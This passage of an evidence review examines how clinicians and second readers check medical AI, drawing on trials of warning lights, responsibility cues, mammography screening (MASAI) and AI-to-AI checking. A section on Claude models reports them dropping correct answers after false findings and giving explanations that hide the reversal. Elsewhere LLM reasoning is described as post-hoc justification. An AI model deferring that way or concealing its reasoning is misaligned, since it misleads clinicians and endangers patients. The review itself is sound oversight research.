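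The best reply to these objections is that they apply to review done badly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that involving a clinician is not enough. They list four things clinicians need for their judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example knows enough to doubt the AI, but she lacks the time and protection to act on her doubt easily. A hospital could give her both. Clinicians also know things about a patient that the AI doesn't, and removing them would lose that information.

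This reply is a persuasive argument against abandoning review, but there is less evidence for the four conditions than one would like. The physicians in the Pakistani trial came close to meeting them, with 20 hours of training, an average of more than 12 minutes per case, conventional resources to check against and complete freedom to ignore the AI. Their accuracy still fell when the advice was wrong. Their training covered LLMs in general, and learning where GPT-4o tends to fail might have helped. But even a hospital that meets all four conditions should test whether its clinicians catch the AI's errors.

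## What makes a clinician's check more effective?

The most promising remedies direct a clinician's attention to the cases where someone is probably wrong. Doctors' scores rose in two randomised trials of this approach, one using a warning signal and the other a reminder about responsibility. The evidence is weaker for having clinicians record their own judgement first, and explanations can help or harm depending on their form. Most of the evidence comes from written cases, and every remedy takes time, requires money or reduces the benefit of correct advice.

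### A warning light on doubtful advice

A doctor with limited time would do best to spend most of it on the AI's wrong recommendations, but these look much like the right ones. Qazi and colleagues had already found that planted errors lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of AI training. They then tested a signal meant to distinguish the wrong recommendations from the right ones. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

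The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes, and a percentage and traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues set the light by asking three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

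Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the score covers all six vignettes, it already includes the effect of any warnings that put doctors off correct advice. However, the interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general reminder. The signal takes little of the doctor's time, but running three more models on every recommendation costs money.

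The overall score also can't show what happens when the light is wrong. A red light on correct advice wastes the doctor's time and may lead her to reject the advice. A green light on wrong advice is probably more dangerous, because it gives her a reason to stop checking. GPT-5.1 was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and could share its mistakes, as even models from different companies can. The researchers inserted the trial's errors, so these may have been easier for the rating models to spot than errors a model makes on its own.

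How often the light can fail before it does harm depends on how doctors respond to it. Let s be the share of the AI's errors that get a red light, a the share of those that the doctor catches, b the share she catches without a red light, and c the share she would catch if there were no lights at all. The signal helps her catch more errors only if

$$s \cdot a + (1-s) \cdot b > c$$

Suppose a clinician would catch 40% of errors with no lights, but with them she catches 60% of the errors marked red and 20% of the rest, because she relaxes when the light isn't red. If the light marks 80% of the errors red, she catches 52% overall. If it marks only 30%, she catches 32%, which is fewer than she would catch without it. With these rates, the light helps only if it marks more than 50% of the errors red.

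False warnings would also be a bigger problem in a clinic than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, and a warning light turns red for 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones, only about 30% of the red lights will mark real errors, and doctors may learn to ignore them.

### Reminding doctors who is responsible

Another idea is that doctors check less carefully when someone else shares the blame. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 licensed physicians in China, in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise theirs.

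One group was a control. The experiment assigned a second group full responsibility for the diagnosis and a third equal responsibility with the AI's developers. The fourth group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", saw cues about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The main outcomes were the share of correct final diagnoses and calibration, meaning the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy.

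| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Chance could explain the equal group's lower accuracy but not its poor calibration. Giving physicians full responsibility had no detectable effect, which casts some doubt on the idea that the threat of liability will make doctors check more carefully.

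It is less clear why the dynamic version worked. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, yet the equal group did worse and the dynamic group did better. Without knowing GPT-5.2's accuracy on these ten cases, we can't tell whether the cues helped physicians catch its errors or made them readier to accept good advice. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and the physicians knew their group's rules. The researchers specified their outcomes in advance but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards.

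A cue that appears whenever the doctor and the AI disagree would be cheap to add to hospital software. But its effect may wear off as doctors get used to dismissing it. It also would not appear when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. If she records her own judgement before seeing it, she can compare the two, and the hospital can later count how often the AI's answer led her to correct a mistake or make one.

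Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they worked through a case. The randomised trial included 70 US physicians and used a version of GPT-4 customised for discussing diagnoses. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who first worked through the case with conventional resources scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could have been due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for the patient.

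The trial is not good evidence that clinicians should look at the AI first to catch its errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so a physician who simply copied it would have done very well. The trial does show that working alone first can slow physicians down when the AI is good. They took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), though that difference could have been chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

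Everett and colleagues also used the recorded first answers to see what the AI's advice changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Physicians who had first worked alone pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers but, unexpectedly, it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the chat included them, compared with 3% when it did not. Doctors who want an independent opinion from an LLM should therefore record their own answer elsewhere and give the model only the case.

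### Uncertainty, sources and reasoning

Hospitals can also change what the clinician sees alongside the AI's answer, for example by showing how uncertain the answer is, its sources, or an account of the AI's reasoning.

A measure of uncertainty shows the clinician which AI outputs to check more carefully, but not what errors to look for. It helps only if the AI is wrong more often when its reported confidence is low. The traffic light is one such measure. Another is a range around the AI's prediction. UCSF has registered a randomised trial to test such ranges on vignettes of patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

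When a model cites sources, the clinician can check its answer against them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an LLM system that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the system's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

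The citations were informative. The system was right 93% of the time when most physicians thought at least one source supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they did not. But the citations also made the system's errors harder to reject. In 48 decisions, the physician had answered correctly alone but the system was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%), while those who thought a citation supported the system kept theirs in 8 of 23 (35%). These numbers are small, and physicians already convinced by the system's answer may have read its citations generously. Even so, all these physicians had recorded their own answer first and still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions, so recording a judgement evidently doesn't guarantee that a clinician will stick to it.

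An explanation of the model's reasoning is the easiest of these to produce, because an LLM can generate one for any answer, right or wrong. Jabbour's trial found little benefit from image overlays, but written reasoning might give a doctor more to challenge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

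| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this compared with the list of five, which may have made radiologists feel that every possibility was already listed. But radiologists shown the bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those shown the reasoning.

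Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference, but this restriction also removed cases where the AI's help mattered most.

Of these displays, sources seem the most useful for catching errors, provided the clinician has time to open them and checks whether they apply to this patient. The clinician's expertise also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that, in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, marking the relevant area of a chest X-ray helped internal medicine and emergency doctors, but the radiologists' improvement was too small to rule out chance.

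### Does relying on AI erode skill?

All these remedies assume that the clinician could do the task without the AI. AHRQ warns of deskilling, in which people who rely on automation gradually get worse at working alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

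A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal if AI caused it, but this was an observational before-and-after comparison, so other causes are possible. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skills but searched less carefully, which would be easier to fix.

Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

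| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figures give a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a similar fall.

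The trial doesn't settle the question, however. It had no group that never used AI, and the inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Most of the endoscopists did only about 100 examinations with AI, and deskilling may take longer. It may also depend on when doctors first use AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later independent colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

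Regular practice without AI could preserve clinicians' ability to find what the software misses and to work when it fails. It would also show the hospital how well its clinicians currently perform alone. But practising on real patients can deprive them of the AI's benefit. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 when they used the AI. Radiologists and pathologists can avoid this problem by practising on old images with known diagnoses. They also get some practice on every case if they record their own reading before seeing the AI's. Endoscopists can't do either so easily, because the AI marks polyps while they search.

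### What a radiologist needs for a meaningful check

Most of these remedies depend on the hospital rather than the individual clinician, and so do the four conditions for meaningful review that Duke Health presented (knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene). Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, lists "cognitive space" instead of time, which is a better term because a clinician can have enough time and still lack the attention. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that institutions should specify who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it.

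Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist six minutes for each chest scan. Her own reading takes five. Comparing it with the AI's takes 15 seconds when they agree and four minutes when they don't, because she has to look again and find the patient's earlier scans. If they disagree on one scan in five, the comparison takes one minute on average:

$$0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1 \text{ minute}$$

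On average, the schedule works. But each disagreement takes nine minutes in all, so a strict six-minute limit would cut her check short on the scans that need it. The hospital should let her spread the time across the whole session. It should also monitor the rate of disagreement. If she disagreed on three in ten scans, she would finish a list of 40 scans 15 minutes late or start skipping checks.

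If the hospital bought the AI to save time and cut the clinician's time for each case to four minutes, she could no longer finish her own reading before looking at the AI's. Pathologists who worked against a ten-second countdown relied more on the AI's estimates, and she would probably do the same.

Time to check the AI's answer is of limited use if the clinician doesn't know the particular product. She needs to know which abnormalities it tends to miss on the hospital's own scanners and how many of its alarms are false. She also needs real authority to disagree. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, disagreeing takes extra work. The hospital could avoid this by asking for the same short note whether she accepts the AI's answer or overrides it.

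Finally, she has to read the scan in time to affect the patient's care. If the software moves scans it rates as normal to the bottom of her list, she may not see a missed lung clot until the next day. If it sends its result straight to the ward, the doctors there may discharge the patient before she opens the scan. The hospital can prevent this by limiting how long any scan may wait and by holding back the AI's result until she signs her report.

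## What does a second reader add, and can it be another AI?

A second reader is a person or system that examines the same case as a routine check on the first reading. It catches the most errors when it fails on different cases from the first reader. Two accurate readers who struggle with the same patients therefore protect those patients less than one would expect from the readers' separate scores. AI can do much of a second reader's work in breast screening, where a large Swedish trial replaced most second readings by radiologists with software and found more cancers. There is far less evidence that one AI can safely check another.

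### How often do both readers miss the same cancer?

Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the radiologist misses 20% of the cancers the AI missed, just as she misses 20% of all the others. Together they miss 20% of 10%, or 2%. But a small or faint tumour is likely to be hard for both. If the radiologist misses 60% of the cancers the AI missed, the two of them miss 6%, three times as many. In general:

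$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{AI misses}) \times P(\text{human misses} \mid \text{AI missed})$$

The radiologist's overall miss rate is 20% in both versions of the example, so a hospital can't predict how well two readers will do as a pair from their separate accuracy. It has to have both read the same cases and count the ones they both get wrong.

Mammography offers some rough evidence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara, a commercial program, correctly classifies most cancers that radiologists detect at screening but only about half of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The software would therefore flag many cancers that radiologists missed, but it is better at the ones they find anyway. (Some interval cancers were too small to see at the screening, or not there yet, so no reader could have caught them.)

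Two radiologists seem to share errors as well. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 Danish screening mammograms. Sensitivity was 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements, with specificity of about 98% in both cases. If the second reader had been as sensitive as the first and their errors had been independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 87% of the cancers. The two readers may have fallen short of 87% because they tended to miss the same cancers, or because they dismissed correct alarms when they settled their disagreements.

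### The cost in false alarms

A screening programme that recalls every woman whom either reader flags will also recall the healthy women whom either reader flags by mistake. Take 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without it. The AI and the radiologist miss 10% and 20% of the cancers, as before, and wrongly flag 5% and 3% of the healthy women. If all their errors are independent, the results depend on the recall rule:

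| Whom the programme recalls | Cancers found, of 100 | Healthy women recalled, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Women the AI flags | 90 | 500 |
| Women the radiologist flags | 80 | 300 |
| Women either one flags | 98 | 785 |
| Women both flag | 72 | 15 |

Recalling every woman whom either reader flags finds eight more cancers than the AI alone, but causes 285 more false alarms. Recalling only women whom both readers flag almost eliminates false alarms but misses 28 cancers, more than either reader would miss alone.

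If the radiologist and the AI tend to make the same errors, the either-reader rule finds fewer cancers but also recalls fewer healthy women than if their errors are independent. If the radiologist misses six of the ten cancers the AI missed, the rule finds 94 cancers instead of 98. If half of her false alarms are ones the AI also raises, it recalls 650 healthy women instead of 785.

Programmes can reduce the extra recalls by having radiologists discuss the mammograms the readers disagree on. This works well only if the radiologists give each reader's flags the right weight. Those in ScreenTrustCAD seem to have given the AI's flags too little.

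### Measuring shared errors before a hospital adopts an LLM

The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose scores a hospital's unaided clinicians and a fixed version of the LLM on the same cases. Each case falls into one of four groups, which the following example shows for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

These numbers are hypothetical. Amoei and colleagues propose a method but collected no new data. As far as they know, nobody has published such a breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM on a hospital's own cases.

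In the example, the clinicians are wrong in 95 of the 1,000 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% of 7.5% of 1,000), but both are wrong in 15. The clinicians err in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases. In the 80 cases where only the clinicians are wrong, the model's advice could prevent the error, but clinicians may reject it. The audit therefore has a second stage, in which clinicians use the model.

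Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. They calculate that even a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because shared errors are so rare that an audit of that size can't reliably distinguish seven shared errors from nine. The pair would pass 60% of audits with 20,000 cases, but few hospitals could have experts establish the right answer for that many patients. When the result is too uncertain, Amoei and colleagues say the hospital should review more cases or restrict the model's use.

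The ratio can also mislead. If a clinician and a model were each independently wrong in 20% of cases, they would share 40 errors per 1,000 and meet the threshold, while the pair in the example shares only 15 and fails. The audit separately requires the model to be accurate enough, which would probably exclude one that is wrong in 20% of cases. Even so, the number of patients both get wrong and how badly those patients could be hurt seem a better guide than the ratio. Amoei and colleagues partly address this by recommending a tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

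Evidence is mixed on whether AI and physicians make different errors. In a study of 2,133 vignettes, Zöller and colleagues found that LLMs' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from those of other LLMs. But in a mammography study, Jiang and colleagues found that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI as a second reader comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden, within the national screening programme, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading by two radiologists.

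In the AI group, the software first gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for examinations that scored 8 or more, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

The figures for workload and for cancers found at screening come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026).

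| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | (comparison) |

Finding the extra cancers did not lead to more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

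Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that everyone missed at screening. The researchers set a limit in advance: the AI group's rate should be no more than 20% above the other group's. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met this limit. That range includes higher rates as well as lower ones, so the result doesn't show that AI prevented any interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions.

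Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have made treatment easier or saved lives, but others might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these cases, for example by showing whether the AI group has fewer cancers at later screenings.

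### Can AI replace one radiologist, or both?

MASAI is strong evidence that software can take over the second reading for most women in a programme that uses two radiologists. If the workload figure counts readings, the 44.2% cut means that about 88% of examinations had one radiologist instead of two. Two radiologists still read the examinations of the women whom the software rated as most at risk.

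But the software was not an independent second reader. The radiologist could see its score, and automation bias might have made her search less carefully when the score was low. If so, the effect was evidently too small to cancel the benefits. The trial also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the marks on the images and how much from concentrating the second radiologist's time on the riskiest examinations, which matters for a hospital that wants to adopt only one of these.

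In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Flagged examinations were discussed only afterwards, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

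For the second figure, the AI alone chose which examinations to discuss, but radiologists still decided whom to recall. They had also read all the mammograms themselves, so a woman whose cancer the AI missed could still get her diagnosis. The figure therefore doesn't show that a programme could do without both radiologists. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination in both groups, so the trial did not test clearing scans with no human reader.

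In many countries only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI would supplement the reader rather than replace one. AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, compared single reading with and without AI support. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The review combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using the combined figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

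### An AI second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis

A second reader of mammograms mostly has to decide whether a woman needs more tests. Checking a diagnosis is more open-ended, because the doctor may have overlooked a disease that nobody has mentioned. Everett and colleagues tested an LLM as a first and as a second opinion, and found no significant difference in overall scores between the two. The physicians who got it as a second opinion are the most relevant here, because they had already committed to an answer.

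The AI's opinion helped these physicians much more than it hurt them. On a 0-to-4 scale for the final diagnosis and next steps, their improvements totaled 102 points and their declines 13. More than half of the improvements were two points or more, while all but one of the declines were a single point. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88. Some of the improvement could have come from looking at the case again, since no group of physicians took a second look without the AI.

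The AI's opinion was less independent than intended because the model tended to repeat the diagnoses that physicians had pasted into the chat. In a sample of 58 cases, its recommended next steps also overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% of cases when it gave the second opinion, compared with 24% when it went first. A model that repeats a physician's wrong diagnosis can't catch the error, and it may make her more confident in it. The model also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same vignette, so whether it caught an error depended partly on luck.

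If the software sent the model only the patient's information, the physician could still argue with the model once both first answers were recorded.

### Should disagreement trigger another human opinion?

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". A physician makes a diagnosis, and an AI then assesses the same evidence. If the AI's assessment matches the diagnosis, no further step is necessary. If it contradicts the diagnosis, another physician must give a second opinion.

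Kempt and Nagel's main concern is responsibility. Two doctors who disagree can explain their reasons to each other and may discover that one of them has overlooked something. An AI system can't take part in such an exchange. A doctor who disagrees with a system that has a good record can't easily justify rejecting its answer, but she can't explain why the answer is right either. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the doctor should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it.

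This argument is somewhat weaker for LLMs, since they give reasons on request and respond to objections. But *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an LLM's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact while leaving out what produced it. A doctor can learn something from such reasoning, but she can't be sure it shows how the model reached its answer.

Under this rule, a second physician would review 140 of the audit's 1,000 hypothetical cases, the ones where the physician and the model disagree (80 plus 60). The physician and the model agree in the other 860, if we assume that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. Of those 860 diagnoses, 15 are wrong, or 1.7%, compared with 9.5% for the physician alone. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a diagnosis is correct, and the hospital needs 140 second opinions from physicians instead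 of 1,000.

If the second physician resolves 90% of the disagreements correctly, 14 will still end in the wrong diagnosis. Adding the 15 shared errors gives 29 errors, down from 95. The rule removes more than two thirds of the errors, but about half of the remaining ones are in cases that nobody reviews. For these 15 patients, the AI's agreement might even do harm, because a physician with a confirmed diagnosis may be slower to reconsider it when the treatment fails.

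The rule also depends heavily on the physician and the model reaching their diagnoses independently. Suppose the model is given the physician's diagnosis and repeats half of the 80 errors it would otherwise have caught. Shared errors rise from 15 to 55, while disagreements fall from 140 to 100, and the hospital might conclude that its physicians were improving. Physicians who look at the AI's answer first cause a similar problem by adopting errors that only the model would have made. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that physicians may use the AI this way and say that professional ethics should discourage it. Software that withholds the AI's answer until the physician has recorded her own would probably be more effective.

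Kempt and Nagel would apply the rule to routine checks, doctors who want advice and patients who ask for a second opinion. Whether a patient is entitled to a second opinion from a human is a separate question. They allow an exception where no doctor is available, because the need for care then outweighs the concern about responsibility.

The rule would be safer if some cases got a second human reader even when the physician and the AI agreed. MASAI did this for the examinations with the highest risk score. For LLMs, Amoei and colleagues suggest giving extra scrutiny to rare, atypical or urgent presentations, where a shared error may be more likely or more dangerous. Random checks are a poor substitute, since rechecking 5% of the 860 agreed cases would mean reviewing 43 diagnoses to find, on average, fewer than one shared error. Over several years, though, the hospital could use them to estimate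 how often agreed diagnoses are wrong.

### Can one AI check another?

A second AI costs less than a second doctor and is not short of time, but two AIs may be wrong about the same patients. LLMs have often learned from much of the same text, and Amoei and colleagues note that they may also have absorbed the habits of thought that mislead doctors. On Zöller's vignettes, LLMs' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors, which suggests that a doctor is the more independent check. If each of two AIs misses 10% of cancers, and the second misses 80% of the cancers the first missed, together they still miss 8% of cancers.

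Using products from different companies should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for any program, just as some tumours are hard for any reader.

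Another approach is to have an AI model play several medical specialists discussing a case. Bokov and colleagues tested this with eight models on published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model gave a separate opinion in each role, then combined the opinions into a joint report through rounds of review. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, including factual grounding and coherence of reasoning.

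This shows that discussion can produce a better report, but it is weak evidence that the panel would catch a mistake its members share. The members of each panel were all the same model in different roles. Another LLM did the scoring, after the researchers had calibrated it against physicians' ratings. The panel also used more computation than a single opinion, and Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts by one model can improve its answers without discussion. They warn against treating consensus as a sign of quality, because pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

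An AI checker may also defer to whatever finding it receives. Roy and colleagues gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered from the image alone and then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers counted how often the models abandoned an answer that had been correct:

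| Model | After a false finding from the tool | After a false finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 77% |

The newest models resisted the tool much better, but none resisted the supposed radiologist. The difference might be due to how the findings were presented rather than to respect for human experts. The tool's finding arrived as structured data, and only if the model called the tool, while the radiologist's arrived as ordinary text in the conversation. Sonnet 5 often didn't call the tool, and when it did, it abandoned 37.5% of its correct answers. These percentages are rough because each model had only 13 to 18 eligible cases.

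The models' explanations almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with the image, and often cited the image in support of the wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 described the diaphragm as normal, then as abnormal after receiving the false finding. A person who read only the second explanation would see a confident interpretation of the scan and no sign that the model had first described the diaphragm as normal. Telling the models to check the tool's findings against the image seemed to reduce the errors, but the sample was too small to be sure.

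A hospital that uses one AI to check another should give the second system the original scan or record and withhold the first system's conclusion. If the two outputs conflict, the hospital can send both to a clinician. Withholding the conclusion is harder when the first system has written a summary or a treatment plan, because the second system has to see the text to assess it. In that case, the hospital could have the second system compare each claim with the patient's record or a medical source.

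Asking the same model to reconsider is a poor alternative. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which Samsel and colleagues asked ten LLMs "Are you sure?" after each had diagnosed a set of vignettes. The question contained no new clinical information, yet overall accuracy fell because the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. As with human review of an accurate system, most of the original answers were right, so there were far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. A doctor who doubts an LLM's diagnosis would do better to check it against a test result, a guideline or a colleague's judgement.

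## Which cases can AI decide without a clinician?

AI is best suited to deciding alone when the task is narrow, a person takes over the unclear cases, and a missed problem is likely to be found before it does lasting harm. Screening people with diabetes for eye damage comes closest to meeting these conditions. Software that clears normal chest X-rays takes a similar approach, but less evidence supports it. The most publicised case is an AI that renews prescriptions in Utah, though recent reports suggest that a doctor still approves every renewal.

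### How deferral works

Deferral divides cases between the AI and clinicians under a rule fixed in advance. The software first checks whether it can handle the case, for example whether the image is sharp enough. It then gives the case a score, such as a probability of disease, and compares the score with a threshold. A clinician reads the case if the score is above the threshold; otherwise the patient gets an all-clear that no clinician has reviewed. Some systems also refer patients with high scores to a specialist without a clinician's review.

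Before using the rule on patients, a hospital should run the software on its own past cases with known outcomes. It can then see how many ill patients the software would have cleared and how much work the rule would have saved.

A simple threshold doesn't account for what clinicians are good at. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with CoDoC, a Google DeepMind system that learned when to defer to a clinician. They gave it past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, CoDoC estimated whether the AI or the clinician was more likely to be right, and assigned new cases accordingly. It did not need the images. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than standard double reading for the same number of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But this was a simulation on old cases,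 so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the mammograms that were difficult for the AI.

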